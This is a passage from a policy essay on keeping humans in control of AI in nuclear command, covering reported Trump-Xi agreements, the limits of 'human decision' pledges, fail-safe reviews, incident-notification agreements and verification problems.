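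Trump and Xi have since discussed AI twice. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI safety channel and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

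Voice of America reported that the written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement. China's account said more generally that AI should remain under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Euronews reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation that week while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

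Bessent's version is far broader than the Lima statement because it applies to all major military action, but it is also much vaguer. A person could be "involved" by approving a launch, watching a screen, or having written the rules the year before. The new term, "superintelligence", is also a problem because a system like Perimeter could run on simple sensors and a few fixed rules, which the term would not cover.

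### What a human decision leaves open

A promise that a human will decide rules out very little. It allows launch on warning, even if the leader who gives the order has eight minutes and sees only a summary written by software. It also allows predelegation, in which an officer such as a colonel has authority in advance to fire, because that officer is human.

| Arrangement | Who decides to fire | Compatible with the Lima wording? |
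|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after an attack | The leader, with hours or days | Yes |
| Launch on warning | The leader, within minutes | Yes |
| Predelegation | A lower commander | Yes |
| Perimeter with duty officers | Officers, after sensors transfer authority to them | Probably |
| Responses chosen in advance, then matched by software | The leader, before the attack | Disputed |
| A machine that forms its own judgment | The machine | No |

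The promise not to automate launch is still worth having, because a person can notice that a warning makes no sense, as Petrov did in 1983. But it restricts only the remedy that states seem least inclined to choose, and it could make the more popular ones more attractive. A state that has made the promise but fears decapitation may instead give more officers authority to fire.

Isabelle Williams makes a related objection in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. It is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on them.

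### Defining the human's job

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Su and colleagues similarly find that states agree on human control without having said which actions it covers. A useful agreement would name those actions. For example, it could require an officer to compare raw data from two kinds of sensors before reading any AI summary. It could also ban software from generating a valid launch order until a person enters a code, and require someone outside the warning center to argue that the alarm is false.

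A military could test rules like these by planting false warnings in exercises and counting how often its officers caught them. To show with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 99 percent, the officers would have to catch about 300 in a row, since officers with a 99 percent catch rate would do that only about 5 percent of the time. Several crews together could complete that many tests in a year. However, the officers would know it was exercise season and might be more alert than on ordinary duty.

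A required check also takes time. If comparing the raw data takes two minutes, a president planning to launch on warning loses two of perhaps eight minutes. States that rely on launch on warning would therefore resist the checks that would help them most, unless they also gave up plans to fire so quickly.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a state's nuclear weapons and related systems to guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, which helped persuade the Navy to put coded locks on its submarine missiles. Congress ordered another in the defense act for 2022. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take AI into account, because older reviews were based on the assumption that systems mostly behave as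 designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

The great advantage of such reviews is that a state can do one alone, without trusting an opponent or showing its secrets to anyone, and benefit even if no other state follows. They would be most useful for finding places where AI has entered nuclear decisions unnoticed, for example through an intelligence report that a chatbot helped write.

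These reviews have two weaknesses. First, software changes much faster than missiles do. If a military updated its models monthly and held a review every five years, reviewers would examine one version in 60, so they would also have to review the process for approving updates. Second, reviewers look for problems that nobody intended. A leader who wants automated launch would learn from a review how to make it more reliable, which might make it more tempting.

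### Incident agreements

States could also agree in advance on what to do when a machine malfunctions. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful model. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They also promised to do so if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could also cover cases where an autonomous ship fired without orders or a false intelligence report had already led forces to move.

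The US-Chinese safety channel agreed in September could carry such messages, but only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The recipient may also doubt the message, since a government whose drone has just sunk a ship would blame a malfunction whether or not there was one. The message would be more convincing if it came with a sacrifice, such as grounding every drone of that type for a week.

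An incident agreement could calm a confrontation between ships that lasts for hours, and perhaps stop a conventional clash from becoming a war. It could do less after a missile warning, which would leave hardly any time for the two sides to talk.

### Checking that others keep their promises

For years, American and Russian inspectors counted missiles at each other's bases. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in early 2026, so they have no current inspections to build on. Even with inspections, software would be harder to check than missiles, because an operator could load a different program an hour after the inspectors left, and no state is likely to let foreigners into its nuclear command centers.

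Hardware may be a little easier to verify. Inspectors might confirm that a launch console needs two people to turn keys several meters apart, and that no cable bypasses the switches. This would show that people had to act at the last step, but not whether the order they obeyed had come from a leader or a computer. Inspections would also be impractical on a submarine at sea.

Verifying a promise not to automate nuclear launch may matter less than verifying limits on missiles, though. A country that secretly builds 200 extra missiles gains an advantage over one that keeps its word. Secretly automating launch makes retaliation more certain, but a secret system deters nobody and raises the risk of a mistaken launch. Most states therefore have their own reasons to keep the promise. The exception is a state so afraid of a decapitation strike that it wants to ensure retaliation at almost any risk,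 and other states could do more to ease that fear than to control its software.
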